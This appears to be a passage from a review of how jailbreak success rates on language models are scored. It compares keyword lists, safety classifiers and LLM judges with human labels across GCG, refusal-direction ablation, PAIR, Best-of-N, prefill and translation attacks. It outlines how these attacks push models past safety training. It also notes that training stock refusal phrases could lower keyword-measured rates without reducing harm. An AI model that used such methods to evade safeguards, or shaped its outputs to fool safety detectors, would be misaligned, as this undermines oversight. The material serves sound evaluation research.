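OpenAI Moderation's result comes from false positives. It flagged 40 Llama 3 responses, but the human reader counted 34 of them as failed attacks. Keyword matching identified 32 of those 34 as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The service received only the responses and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, so Llama 3's worse score came largely from the wording of its refusals.

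### The lead of one attack over another

Refusal-direction ablation scored so far above GCG that every detector ranked it higher, though the size of the gap varied by detector.

| Detector | Ablation, Llama 2 | Ablation, Llama 3 | Lead over GCG, Llama 2 | Lead over GCG, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 76.5% | 83.1% | 69.8 points | 76.8 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91.2% | 96.3% | 84.5 | 90.5 |
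| HarmBench classifier | 88.7% | 90.8% | 84.3 | 88.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 66.2% | 65.8% | 62.7 | 58.1 |
| LLM judge, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 88.5% | 90.4% | 83.9 | 85.8 |
| LLM judge, safe/unsafe, no criteria | 89.8% | 93.3% | 85.4 | 88.1 |
| LLM judge, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 91.5% | 97.1% | 85.2 | 91.0 |
| LLM judge, yes/no, with criteria | 86.5% | 91.3% | 82.1 | 86.7 |

Nobody labelled the ablation responses, but the reported rates show that the detectors' error rates on them differed from those on GCG. On GCG, the HarmBench classifier had a recall of 56% and a false positive rate below 1%. With those error rates, it could not report a success rate above about 56%, but it reported 89% and 91% for ablation. Its recall must therefore have been far higher on ablation than on GCG, unless it wrongly flagged about nine in ten failures. The same argument applies to OpenAI Moderation,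 which had a recall of 27% on GCG and reported 66% for ablation.

This is probably because the two attacks succeed on different requests. At least 23 of the 48 GCG successes were responses to misinformation requests, a kind of success both detectors tend to miss. Ablation made the models answer most of the 520 requests, so misinformation was probably a smaller share of its successes. If so, a detector's recall can change between attacks even when responses to the same request look similar, and recall estimated from GCG could not be used to correct the ablation rate.

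### Replacing the detectors in a scanner

Erez and colleagues ran a larger swap in garak, where 82% of the built-in detectors use fixed rules, such as searching for a string. The team ran 25 categories of attack against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, collecting about 23,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Garak's own detectors and an LLM judge, Grok 4.1, both scored every pair. The judge used one general set of instructions for all the categories. For each category, the team calculated the share of responses on which the two verdicts differed.

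This disagreement was above 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and above 50% in six. It ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category. A disagreement rate is an upper limit on how far the success rate can move. A disagreement of 20% moves the success rate by 20 points if all the disagreements go the same way, but leaves it unchanged if they go equally in both directions, as happened with the 1–5 judge above.

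The 97% disagreement indicates a systematic reversal, although Erez and colleagues describe disagreement above 50% as close to random. Two detectors that each tossed a fair coin would disagree about half the time. To disagree 97% of the time, one has to return "success" almost whenever the other returns "failure". On the Misleading category, the fixed rules matched the study's reference labels on only 2.0% of responses, so inverting their verdicts would have matched 98%. Perhaps the rules and the LLM judge use opposite definitions of success on these prompts, or perhaps the software flips a label, and either problem is easier to fix than random noise.

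#### The reference is another model

The reference labels come from a third detector, GPT-5.2, which Erez and colleagues call a verifier. It receives the attack's goal, the prompt and the response, but not the other detectors' verdicts, and follows a short procedure before giving its own verdict. Across the 22 categories with high disagreement, Grok matched the verifier 89% of the time and garak's own detectors 72%. Two other LLM judges, GPT-4o and Phi-4, matched it 85% and 82% of the time, and a majority vote of the three judges matched it 88% of the time.

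These percentages measure agreement with a verifier model, although the paper calls them accuracy. The first author labelled 200 responses to check the verifier, which matched 93% of the labels (a kappa of 0.85), with ten false positives and four misses. If the verifier is right 93% of the time in general, a detector that matches it 89% of the time is right between 82% and 96% of the time, with the low end applying if the two models make the same mistakes. For the fixed rules, the range is 65% to 79%. The ranges do not overlap, so Grok's overall lead is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The figures for single categories are much weaker evidence, because the 200 labels average only eight for each of the 25 categories.

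Fixed rules did better than Grok in four categories:

| Category | Fixed rules | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AV Spam Scanning | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| ANSI Escape | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |

In the first three, an attack succeeds if the model outputs particular text, such as a test signature that antivirus software recognises, a terminal control code or a passage from its training data. A string search suits that task, while an LLM judge may count an attempt as a success. Even the verifier wrongly counted some partial attempts as successes on ANSI Escape.

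On TAP, an adaptive attack similar to PAIR, Phi-4 matched the verifier on 94% of responses, so Grok's low score is hard to attribute to LLM judges in general. The fixed rules in garak also don't do steadily worse as attacks use more feedback. They matched the verifier on 66% of responses to DAN (a family of ready-made role-play templates), 82% of responses to TAP and 95% of responses to adversarial suffixes (the kind of text that GCG produces).

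Erez and colleagues also worked out which detectors are worth replacing with Grok. They started with the categories where Grok helped most, and agreement with the verifier rose from 72% to 82% for an extra $0.15 per scan, and to 89% for $1.66. Agreement peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements and fell slightly when Grok replaced the rest, for a total of $5.25. The peak is somewhat inflated because they used the same data to choose the replacements and to measure the benefit.

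#### What "±33%" means

The paper's abstract says that reported vulnerability scores can vary by up to ±33% depending on the evaluator. This looks like a margin of error, and the appendix does call the bars around each rate confidence intervals. But each bar simply extends from the success rate, in both directions, by the share of responses on which Grok and the verifier disagreed:

$$\text{ASR} \pm (1 - \text{agreement})$$

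This bar is best read as a worst case, showing how far the rate would move if every disagreement between the two models went the same way. Unlike a confidence interval, it has no stated probability of containing the true value, and it doesn't narrow as the sample grows if the models keep disagreeing at the same rate. Its width is zero when the models agree on every response, even if the sample is small or both models are wrong.

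The 33 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. In the Topic category, which tests whether a model engages with controversial subjects, Grok matched the verifier on 59.5% of responses. By the formula, the bar there should be about ±40 percentage points. No detector in the study scored above 63% in this category. Erez and colleagues suggest that when every detector does badly, the definition of success may be unclear.

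### Definitions, errors and cutoffs

Some disagreements between detectors come from mistakes, and others come from differences in what the detectors are designed to flag. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, Llama 3 responds to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard and OpenAI Moderation flag it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the yes/no judge treat it as parody and so as a failed attack. All four may be applying their own criteria correctly. Similarly, 23 of OpenAI Moderation's 35 misses were responses to misinformation requests, which the service is unsuited to judging because it has no category for misinformation.

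A detector can correctly apply a poor definition of an undesirable response. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A keyword search could apply that rule without error, but the resulting attack success rate would have nothing to do with safety.

Flagging a refusal because it mentions a bomb is an error under almost any definition of a successful attack. The gap between the HarmBench classifier and the yes/no judge also suggests error, because both use nearly the same criterion, whether the response is an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour. The judge found 39 of the 48 successes and the classifier found 27. The classifier was given only the first 1,500 characters of each response, which may explain part of the difference.

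Mu made the reverse comparison, with one model and different instructions. Five of the study's six detectors use an LLM judge, and Mu gave all five the same underlying model. On 330 responses that were not refusals, of which human labels counted 73 as successes, the published scores imply about 30 false positives with JailbreakBench's single grading prompt and about 10 with JADES's weighted sub-questions. The reported attack success rates would be about 26% and 23%, against 22% by the human labels. The JailbreakBench prompt produced about three times as many false positives, but its rate was only about three points higher because it also missed more successes.

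The cutoff for success can change the reported rate even when the scores stay the same. Wan and colleagues' 1–5 judge gives a rate of 4.6% if a score of 3 or more counts as success. If only the maximum score counts, as in some papers, the rate drops to 1.3% and kappa falls from 0.65 to 0.31. The 0–10 judge's rate depends little on the cutoff, ranging from 5.6% to 6.2%, because nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 10. A scale with more steps therefore does not necessarily make the cutoff matter more.

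Even the choice between "above" and "at least" in a success threshold can change whether a response counts as a success. StrongREJECT's ratings for specificity and convincingness each run from 1 to 5, and its formula rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. A response rated 3 for each gets exactly 0.5, so it counts as a success if the threshold is "at least 0.5" but not if it is "above 0.5".

Cutoffs are the easiest of the three causes to isolate, since anyone with the saved scores can recalculate the rate with a different cutoff. Telling a difference in definition from an error takes more work, because someone has to read the response and judge whether the verdict was right by the detector's own criterion, rather than whether the attack succeeded.

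### Other attacks and larger budgets

Two attacks are too few to show whether detectors disagree more when attacks adapt. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, using 50 AdvBench requests per model. They scored the responses with a keyword list, a classifier trained on human preferences between responses, and Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's grading instructions. The table gives the share of requests that counted as successes, averaged over the three models.

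| Attack | Candidate responses per request | Keyword list | Classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 5 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
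| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Leaving out the last row, the LLM judge's ranking is almost exactly the reverse of the keyword list's. The translation attack ranks first by the keyword list and last by the judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of its responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, with no refusal phrase and no answer.

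The two attacks that rewrite their prompts over several rounds, PAIR and repeated rewriting, also have large gaps between the keyword list and the judge, at 71 and 65 points, compared with 39 for GCG. An attack that keeps rewording a request may drift towards a harmless version, which the model then answers. The experiment can't establish that adaptation affects keyword detectors in this way, because more than the detector changed. When an attack produced several candidates, the keyword list counted a success if any of them lacked a refusal phrase, a separate model picked the response for the classifier, and the judge took its own highest score. Extra candidates gave the keyword list more chances to err, but they cannot be the whole explanation, since persuasion had five candidates and a gap of only nine points. There were no independent human labels to show which detector was more accurate.

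Detectors that agree when each request gets one response can disagree when more responses are sampled. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 unmodified requests, with no jailbreak. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% by all three detectors. With 100 responses per request, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% by the keyword list, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the share at about 42%. Some of the extra "successes" were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request.

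*Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of Best-of-N, made a much larger swap. It scored the same 12 million responses from Qwen2.5-3B with two safety classifiers, IBM's Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of the responses and HarmBench 0.3%. The gap is not simply a result of HarmBench being stricter, because only 0.12% of the responses were flagged by both. Granite Guardian therefore missed more than half of the responses that HarmBench flagged, even though it flagged about 15 times as many overall.

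The difference nearly disappears when successes are counted per request. Each of the 400 requests had 30,000 responses, and HarmBench flagged at least one response for 398 of the requests. When both classifiers had to flag the same response, 377 requests still had at least one success. With so many responses per request, a false positive rate of a fraction of a percent could produce the same result.

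Swapping detectors also changes the attack success rate on conversations. In *MUSE* (2026), the compliance rate on the same 190 turns was 12.1% with one judge and 4.7% with another. In *MT-JailBench* (2026), some attacks' success rates fell sharply when three judges had to agree.

Swapping detectors without human labels still gives a lower bound on error. If two detectors apply the same definition and disagree on 40% of responses, their error rates must add up to at least 40%, so at least one of them is wrong on 20% of responses or more, though the swap doesn't show which. Agreement doesn't show that either detector is accurate, because both could miss the same successes. Swaps alone therefore can't show whether recall falls as attacks adapt, however many responses they cover.

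## Keyword lists and refusal classifiers checked against human readers

For keyword lists and refusal classifiers, human readers have a narrow question to answer: did the model decline the request?

### How a refusal list labels a response

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a keyword detector that counts a response as a refusal if it opens with a provider's block notice or an API error, or if it contains any of 30 refusal phrases, regardless of case. The detector counts all other responses as successful attacks unless they are shorter than 10 characters.

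*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 23 refusal phrases and searches only the first 150 characters of each response, or about 25 words. The list in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) has entries as short as "Sorry" and "As an", and the second also matches "As an example".

Rules like these can fail in four ways. In the simplest, the model refuses in words that aren't on the list, so the attack counts as successful. *REFLECTOR* (2026) gives the example "I think it's illegal to do so".

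Empty and off-topic answers also count as successes. *REFLECTOR* also gives the example of a model that outputs "####". A 10-character minimum would catch that string but not a longer one. Nguyen and colleagues used a translation attack to ask Vicuna for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer and got back a garbled English version of the request.

A refusal may also quote the harmful request. A program that searches the whole response will still find "I cannot", but one that searches only the first 150 characters can miss it if the refusal begins by restating a long request. Quotation is a bigger problem for the compliance matchers that Noumi and colleagues discuss.

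All these errors inflate the attack success rate, but a keyword list can also deflate it by counting a harmful answer as a refusal because it contains a listed phrase. When Nguyen and colleagues ran their persuasion attack on Vicuna, it succeeded on all 50 requests according to the LLM judge but on only 46 according to the keyword list. For each of the other four, every candidate response contained a listed phrase, including at least one that the judge rated a success, though nobody checked those verdicts by hand.

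### Refusals in 200 biosecurity responses

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 631 requests to design toxin proteins, without jailbreaks. To validate the paper's refusal detector, two annotators labelled 200 responses drawn from across the models as refusals or compliance. They agreed on 90.5% of the responses (a kappa of 0.81) and settled the rest by discussion. The final labels were 94 refusals and 106 compliant responses.

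The team checked three detectors against these labels: a list of 31 phrases from HarmBench, GPT-4o with a grading prompt, and the classifier from the refusal benchmark SORRY-Bench, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on human labels. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Refusals found (of 94) | Compliant responses labelled as refusals (of 106) | Implied compliance rate | Kappa |
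|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | | | 53.0% | |
| Keyword list | 53 | 4 | 71.5% | 0.54 |
| SORRY-Bench classifier | 87 | 13 | 50.0% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 2 | 57.0% | 0.88 |

The keyword list missed 41 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. When it did find a refusal it was usually right, in 53 cases out of 57. (Quan and colleagues describe this precision as the highest of the three, but their own figures give GPT-4o 84 out of 86.)

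The SORRY-Bench classifier's rate is close to the human readers' rate partly because its errors offset each other. It missed 7 refusals and wrongly counted 13 other responses as refusals. How much the errors offset each other depends on the mix of responses. For a model that complied with only 5% of requests, the same error rates would produce a reported rate of 11% with the classifier, 15% with GPT-4o and 46% with the keyword list.

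Quan and colleagues chose the classifier because it runs on a single GPU, whereas GPT-4o would have needed about 20,000 paid calls. They also point out that the classifier's kappa with the final labels, 0.80, nearly equals the kappa between the two annotators. This comparison overstates how close the classifier comes to a human annotator. The annotators disagreed on only 19 responses, and the final label for each of those must match one of them. If they kept the labels they agreed on, an annotator matches the final labels about 95% of the time on average, compared with 90% for the classifier and 94% for GPT-4o.

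The sample has about six responses per model, too few to show whether error rates differ between models. The team simulated how the classifier's errors would affect the final measure of risk and found that it changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, but the simulation gave every model the same error rates. The effect is small partly because a later stage of the test discards any response without a usable protein sequence, which removes most of the refusals the classifier missed.

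The results of the later stages are a reason for caution about refusal detection in general, because they suggest that even a perfect refusal classifier would have been a poor guide to danger here. Ministral-3-8B refused none of the requests, yet only 0.6% of its responses contained a sequence of usable length, and none passed the software checks for a plausible toxin. Across the 32 models, the correlation between the refusal rate and the share of responses that passed those checks was −0.05. The checks are computational predictions, not laboratory tests.

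### When a defence changes how a model declines

Brugere and colleagues compared a keyword list with an LLM judge on two defences against refusal-direction ablation, an attack that removes a model's internal refusal direction. Both defences, INSEP and ART, train the model to keep refusing after the attack. The team collected responses to 500 harmful prompts from Llama-3.2-1B under each defence. They searched each response for the list's 23 phrases and asked the judge whether the response refused or declined to help. They then read every response on which the two detectors disagreed.

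The paper reports 88% agreement for INSEP and 65% for ART, but its published counts give 89% (443 of 497 responses) and 64% (320 of 500). The judge returned no label for three INSEP responses.

| | INSEP | ART |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance by keyword list | 157 (31.6%) | 492 (98.4%) |
| Compliance by LLM judge | 105 (21.1%) | 314 (62.8%) |
| Compliance after reading the disagreements | 144 (29.0%) | 314 (62.8%) |
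| Keyword errors | 12 | 173 |
| Judge errors | 41 | 0 |
| Ambiguous responses | 1 | 7 |

Of the 173 keyword errors on ART, 163 were non-answers. When asked for instructions on hacking a corporate network, for example, the model wrote "I'm not sure what you're asking me to do" and then offered to help. To check whether the model would go on to comply, the team told it to continue or repeated the request. None of the 163 follow-ups produced a harmful response, and in 159 the model repeated its non-answer word for word.

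Among the responses that did not comply, excluding ambiguous ones, the keyword list wrongly counted 12 of 352 as successes for INSEP (3%) and 172 of 179 for ART (96%). The list, the prompts and the underlying model were the same, so the difference comes from how each defended model declines. If ART's model had written "I cannot help with that" in 163 of those cases, its keyword rate would have fallen from 98% to 66%, but attackers would have received just as much harmful material. A developer could lower the keyword rate in the same way by training a model to use stock refusal phrases.

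All three sets of figures show more compliance under ART, so the ranking of the defences does not change. But the gap between them is 67 percentage points with the keyword list, about twice the 34 points after the hand check.

The LLM judge was not a stable reference either. It labelled 40 INSEP responses as refusals although the model had complied at least in part. In one of them, the model noted the possible consequences of stealing a neighbour's Christmas decorations and then gave steps for doing it. Brugere and colleagues' conclusion that the judge is the more faithful detector holds for ART and for the two sets combined, where the judge made 41 errors and the list made 185, but the list did better on INSEP alone.

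These counts are correct only if both detectors are right whenever they agree, and there is reason to doubt that. The team also measured harm on different prompts, using a classifier that scores how fully a response fulfils the request, from 0 to 1. Averaged over five attacks on the same Llama model, the harm score was 0.04 for ART and 0.09 for INSEP, so ART looks safer on this measure even though it refused less. The results can't be compared directly because the prompts differ, but many of the 313 ART responses that both detectors counted as compliance were probably of little use to an attacker.

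### Empty jailbreaks

An empty jailbreak is a response that doesn't refuse but gives the attacker nothing useful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) drew attention to the problem in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* after trying to reproduce a published 43% success rate on GPT-4 for an attack that consisted of translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The original paper printed the beginning of a response that seemed to give bomb-making instructions, but most of the full responses in the new test were uninformative or incoherent.

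The team then hired five people to rate responses to 60 forbidden requests under 17 jailbreaks. Few of the jailbreaks worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 2, so the researchers added Dolphin, a model without safety training, to get enough harmful answers. The raters scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the scores to a 0 to 1 scale and used the median for each response as the reference. The final set had 1,361 labelled responses. In the table, bias is the average difference between the detector's score and the human score, with positive values meaning the detector scored higher. The last column shows how well the detector's ranking of the jailbreaks matches the human ranking.

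| Detector | Bias | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| LLM prompted to detect refusal | +0.35 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| OpenAI Moderation | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT grading prompt | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The keyword list's bias and absolute error imply that overestimates made up about 92% of its total error. Using an LLM to detect refusals instead helped only somewhat, which suggests that phrase matching is the smaller part of the problem. A detector that recognised every refusal would still give an empty answer the highest score.

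A rank correlation of −0.39 over 17 jailbreaks could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that keyword lists rank attacks backwards. It does show that this list failed to rank them usefully, while the HarmBench classifier ranked the same jailbreaks well. StrongREJECT had an advantage in this test because the raters judged how useful a response is to an attacker, which is what StrongREJECT is designed to measure.

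According to Souly and colleagues, the responses are empty because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it worse at the task. In two further experiments, they found that rewriting prompts with jailbreak methods significantly reduced models' ability to respond to them. A jailbreak that stops the model from writing working code is of little use to an attacker who wants help with hacking.

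Later studies support the main finding. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also found that keyword matching correlated poorly with human judgements, and that attacks commonly failed because the response was unhelpful. The paper attributes this mainly to the irrelevant content that jailbreaks introduce, a slightly different explanation from a loss of capability. Nguyen and colleagues found the widest gap between the keyword list and the LLM judge for a translation attack whose four languages also included Scots Gaelic. Mu adds that detectors that split the judgement into parts, as StrongREJECT does, may be better at rejecting answers that only look compliant.

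### Do sophisticated attacks make the errors worse?

Stronger attacks are likely to produce more false positives, partly because some of them force an agreeable opening. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is", and the model continues. GCG searches for suffixes that make such an opening likely. If the model then refuses, a program that searches only the first 150 characters can miss the refusal, and if the model rambles instead, there is no refusal phrase to find.

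Other attacks translate the request or bury it in a story, which degrades the answer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEMA* that a conversation can also drift to a harmless topic without any refusal.

A refusal list can also mislead an adaptive attack that uses it to guide its search, because the search then favours any output that avoids the listed phrases, including non-answers. Some of the attacks that Brugere and colleagues ran choose which layer of the model to edit partly by counting listed refusals on 40 prompts, with a penalty for damaging the model. The list covers few of the ways ART's model declines, so these counts provide little guidance. The attacks on ART may therefore be weaker than they could be, which would make ART look safer on the harm score even though a separate classifier calculates it.

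In the human-labelled data, keyword lists don't make steadily more errors as attacks become more sophisticated. Their false positive rate was about 3% on the GCG responses that Wan and colleagues labelled and 44% on the biosecurity requests, which used no jailbreak. This comparison is rough because the lists and labelling criteria differ. But together with the contrast between INSEP and ART, it suggests that the way a model declines affects the error rate more than the attacker's effort does. Llama 2 and Llama 3, which Wan and colleagues tested, evidently refuse in stock phrases.

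For the same attack, the gap between detectors also varies with the target model. Nguyen and colleagues found that the keyword list gave repeated rewriting a higher success rate than the LLM judge did, by 34 percentage points on Vicuna and 96 points on Qwen3. This comparison had no human labels, so some of the difference could be the judge's error.

Souly and colleagues' human ratings suggest that keyword error rates vary between attacks. If the list had made errors at similar rates on all 17 jailbreaks, its ranking of them would have been much closer to the human ranking. But many of those jailbreaks were ready-made prompts from websites and earlier papers, so the result is weak evidence about adaptive attacks. A direct test would apply one list to a static and an adaptive attack on the same model and have people read both sets of responses.

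Even if false positives become more frequent, they may distort the reported attack success rate less when the attack is strong. A false positive rate of 44% adds about 40 points to the reported rate when 10% of attacks succeed, but only about 9 points when 80% succeed.

### What keyword lists are good for

Researchers still use keyword lists in 2026, partly because they are free to run. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* applies one to about 215,000 responses at no cost. A list also produces the same results every time, whereas a provider can change a hosted judge model and make old results impossible to reproduce, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge. And when a list misclassifies a response, anyone can see which phrase caused the error.

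Lists are also usually right when they label a response a refusal. In the biosecurity sample, 53 of 57 such labels were correct. The list that Brugere and colleagues used labelled 348 responses as refusals, and the LLM judge gave 346 of them the same label. Of the other two, one was a real refusal and one was a compliant answer that contained "sorry".

A researcher could therefore use the list to label the obvious refusals and send only the remaining responses to a judge or a human reader. This would have labelled 340 of the 497 INSEP responses but only 8 of the 500 from ART, so it saves little work on a model that declines in unusual ways. It also loses some recall. In the biosecurity sample, the four compliant responses that the list had labelled as refusals would never have reached the judge.

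Running a keyword list alongside a judge can also show which responses are worth reading. Brugere and colleagues read the 234 responses, out of nearly 1,000, on which their two detectors disagreed, and found 226 detector errors. The errors this method misses probably include empty answers, since neither detector checks whether an answer is useful.

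## A human audit of safety judges across five attack types

*A Coin Flip for Safety* comes close to directly testing whether judges do worse on adaptive attacks. The researchers ran static and adaptive attacks on the same models, collected human labels for 6,642 responses, and compared four safety judges with those labels. They concluded that judges perform "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" when scoring attacks, though in their closing section they say judges do no better than a coin flip. Some of the same researchers had already argued in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) that small datasets and unreliable evaluation can make it impossible to compare attacks fairly.

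The team randomly drew 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests so that each combination of attack and target would have enough labels. The targets were four models that anyone can download: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. The team left out commercial models because providers change them without notice and often suspended accounts that submitted harmful requests.

| Attack | How it works | Does a judge's score guide it? |
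|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Sends the plain request and samples responses | No |
| GCG | Adjusts a suffix to make an affirmative opening more likely | No |
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the prompt after seeing the response | The paper describes it both ways |
| Best-of-N | Samples up to 10,000 responses to randomly altered prompts | Only in choosing which response to keep |
| GCG-REINFORCE | Adjusts a suffix to make responses that a judge rates as harmful more likely | Yes, throughout the search |

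*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced GCG-REINFORCE, notes that GCG's affirmative opening is usually not tailored to the model under attack.

The four tested judges were Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard (a safety classifier from Nvidia) and JailJudge (a judge trained to score jailbreaks).

### Which responses people labelled

Readers saw the original request and the response, and graded the model's compliance from 1 to 5. Level 1 is an explicit refusal. At level 2, the model seems to engage but redirects the conversation or gives incomplete information. Level 3 is partial compliance, level 4 is compliance with reservations, and level 5 is full compliance. Levels 3 to 5 count as harmful. The scale measures whether the model tried to comply, so malware that would not run can still count as harmful.

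The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and used the labelling service Labelbox for the other 4,272. The total is 6,642, although one passage in the paper gives 6,442. Labelbox's labellers first had to pass a quiz of ten examples. The researchers also reviewed 90 assignments by hand and found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful.

A fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT scored every response from 0 to 1, and human readers labelled only those above 0.5 rather than a random sample. The team did this to save money, because most attempts fail and reading thousands of refusals would turn up few disagreements. But nobody read the successful attacks that StrongREJECT missed, so the study can't measure StrongREJECT's recall, and it can test the other four judges only on responses that StrongREJECT flagged.

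The paper reports that 1,437 responses were labelled harmful (78%) and 5,205 harmless (22%). The counts and percentages can't both be right, since 1,437 of 6,642 is 22%. The counts are more likely to be correct, because the paper also reports that labels become less common from level 1 to level 5. If the counts are correct, about one in five of StrongREJECT's positives was a real success, rather than about four in five.

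### Accuracy on the balanced set

To compare the four judges, the researchers took equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses from each of the 20 combinations of attack and target. This left 2,746 responses, on which random guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of failed attacks that the judge correctly rejects:

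$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{r + (1-f)}{2}$$

so *r* − *f*, the quantity that the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by, is twice the accuracy minus 1. At 57% accuracy it is 0.14, and at 53% it is 0.06. A judge with such a small difference between *r* and *f* flags failed attacks almost as often as successful ones.

Changing the threshold didn't make the judges reliable. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG, where 0.5 is chance.

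Accuracy also varied with the combination of attack and target. On direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for Gemma-27B. The researchers take this as evidence that an attack's effect on a judge depends on how the target responds. This comparison is weak support because the average combination has only 137 responses in the balanced set. With that many in each group, the 95% interval for the 13-point gap runs from about 1 to 25 points. The researchers also chose the example from 80 accuracy figures (four judges on 20 combinations), and the largest gaps among so many noisy figures will be partly due to chance.

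### Is a judge with 50% accuracy a coin flip?

The way the team selected responses could produce an accuracy near 50% even for a good judge. Suppose an attack yields 10,000 responses, of which 500 are successes. A judge correctly flags 440 of the successes and wrongly flags 440 of the 9,500 failures, so its overall accuracy is about 95%. If people label only the 880 flagged responses, the judge's accuracy on them is 50%, because half of them are failures.

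The judge in this example selected the responses it was then tested on, whereas the four judges in the study were different models from StrongREJECT. A second judge with the same error rates but independent errors would be right about 92% of the time on the same 880 responses. If it made exactly the same mistakes as the first, it would be right 50% of the time. The low accuracy in the study could therefore mean that the four judges are bad at scoring attacks in general, or that they tend to fail on the same responses as StrongREJECT. Without labels on unflagged responses, nobody can tell how much each contributes.

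Other results suggest that at least some of these judges do better on responses that another judge hasn't preselected. Wan and colleagues labelled every GCG response in their test. The HarmBench classifier had a recall of 56% and a false positive rate below 1%, which imply an accuracy of about 78% on a balanced set. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested a dedicated classifier on 596 human-labelled responses from HarmBench's validation set and found a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. The targets and attacks differ, so neither result refutes the audit, but both suggest that "near chance" doesn't describe these judges in general.

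The judges also did not behave like coin flips on the audit's own data. On responses that all the other judges got wrong, three judges with overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59% were right only 23%, 17% and 30% of the time. Coin flips would have been right half the time. The judges share some tendency that differs from the human labels, such as flagging any response that discusses the harmful topic in detail. If every judge did that, and every response in the audit discussed the topic in detail, each judge would be right about the successful attacks, wrong about the failed ones and 50% accurate overall.

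Errors in the human labels could account for a small part of the problem. If 5% of the labels were wrong, as the check of 90 assignments suggests, even a perfect judge would be about 90% accurate on the balanced set, which is far above what the judges achieved.

Borderline responses may matter more, because both level 2, which counts as harmless, and level 3, which counts as harmful, can describe an incomplete answer. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) separately audited 240 responses, deliberately including many on which judges disagreed, and let its two readers label a response as ambiguous or partial. After the readers settled their differences, only 132 responses had a clear label. GPT-4o matched the readers on 103 of these (about 78%) and Llama Guard on 102 (about 77%). The judges therefore did much better than chance on the clearly labelled responses, even though this sample was also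 selected to be hard.

### How often StrongREJECT's positives were right

The team labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had marked as positive. This makes the other judges' accuracy hard to interpret, but it is the right sample for measuring StrongREJECT's precision. If the counts are correct, that precision was 22% over the labelled responses. This is arguably the most informative number in the study, though the paper doesn't present it that way. The figure pools the attacks and depends on how many responses the team labelled from each, so it isn't the precision for any one attack.

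Readers counted partial and factually wrong answers as harmful, so a stricter standard that required useful content would have lowered precision even further.

The most common label was level 1, explicit refusal, which is also odd because StrongREJECT had scored all of these responses above 0.5. Levels 1 and 2 together cover 5,205 responses, so at least 2,603 must be at level 1. The classifier may mistake many refusals for compliance, or readers may have put garbled or off-topic text at level 1 because the scale has no level for it. In the second case, many of the errors would be empty jailbreaks, which Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to catch. The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

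Precision drops when successes are rare, so a judge with a precision as low as 22% isn't necessarily bad at telling successes from failures. If three attempts in 1,000 succeed, a judge with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of only 1% has a precision of about 21%. Low precision on an attack that makes thousands of tries therefore doesn't show that its responses are harder to classify.

### How Best-of-N falls from best to worst

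The researchers corrected reported attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. Among the attacks compared in the case they chose for the paper's opening figure, Best-of-N had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate.

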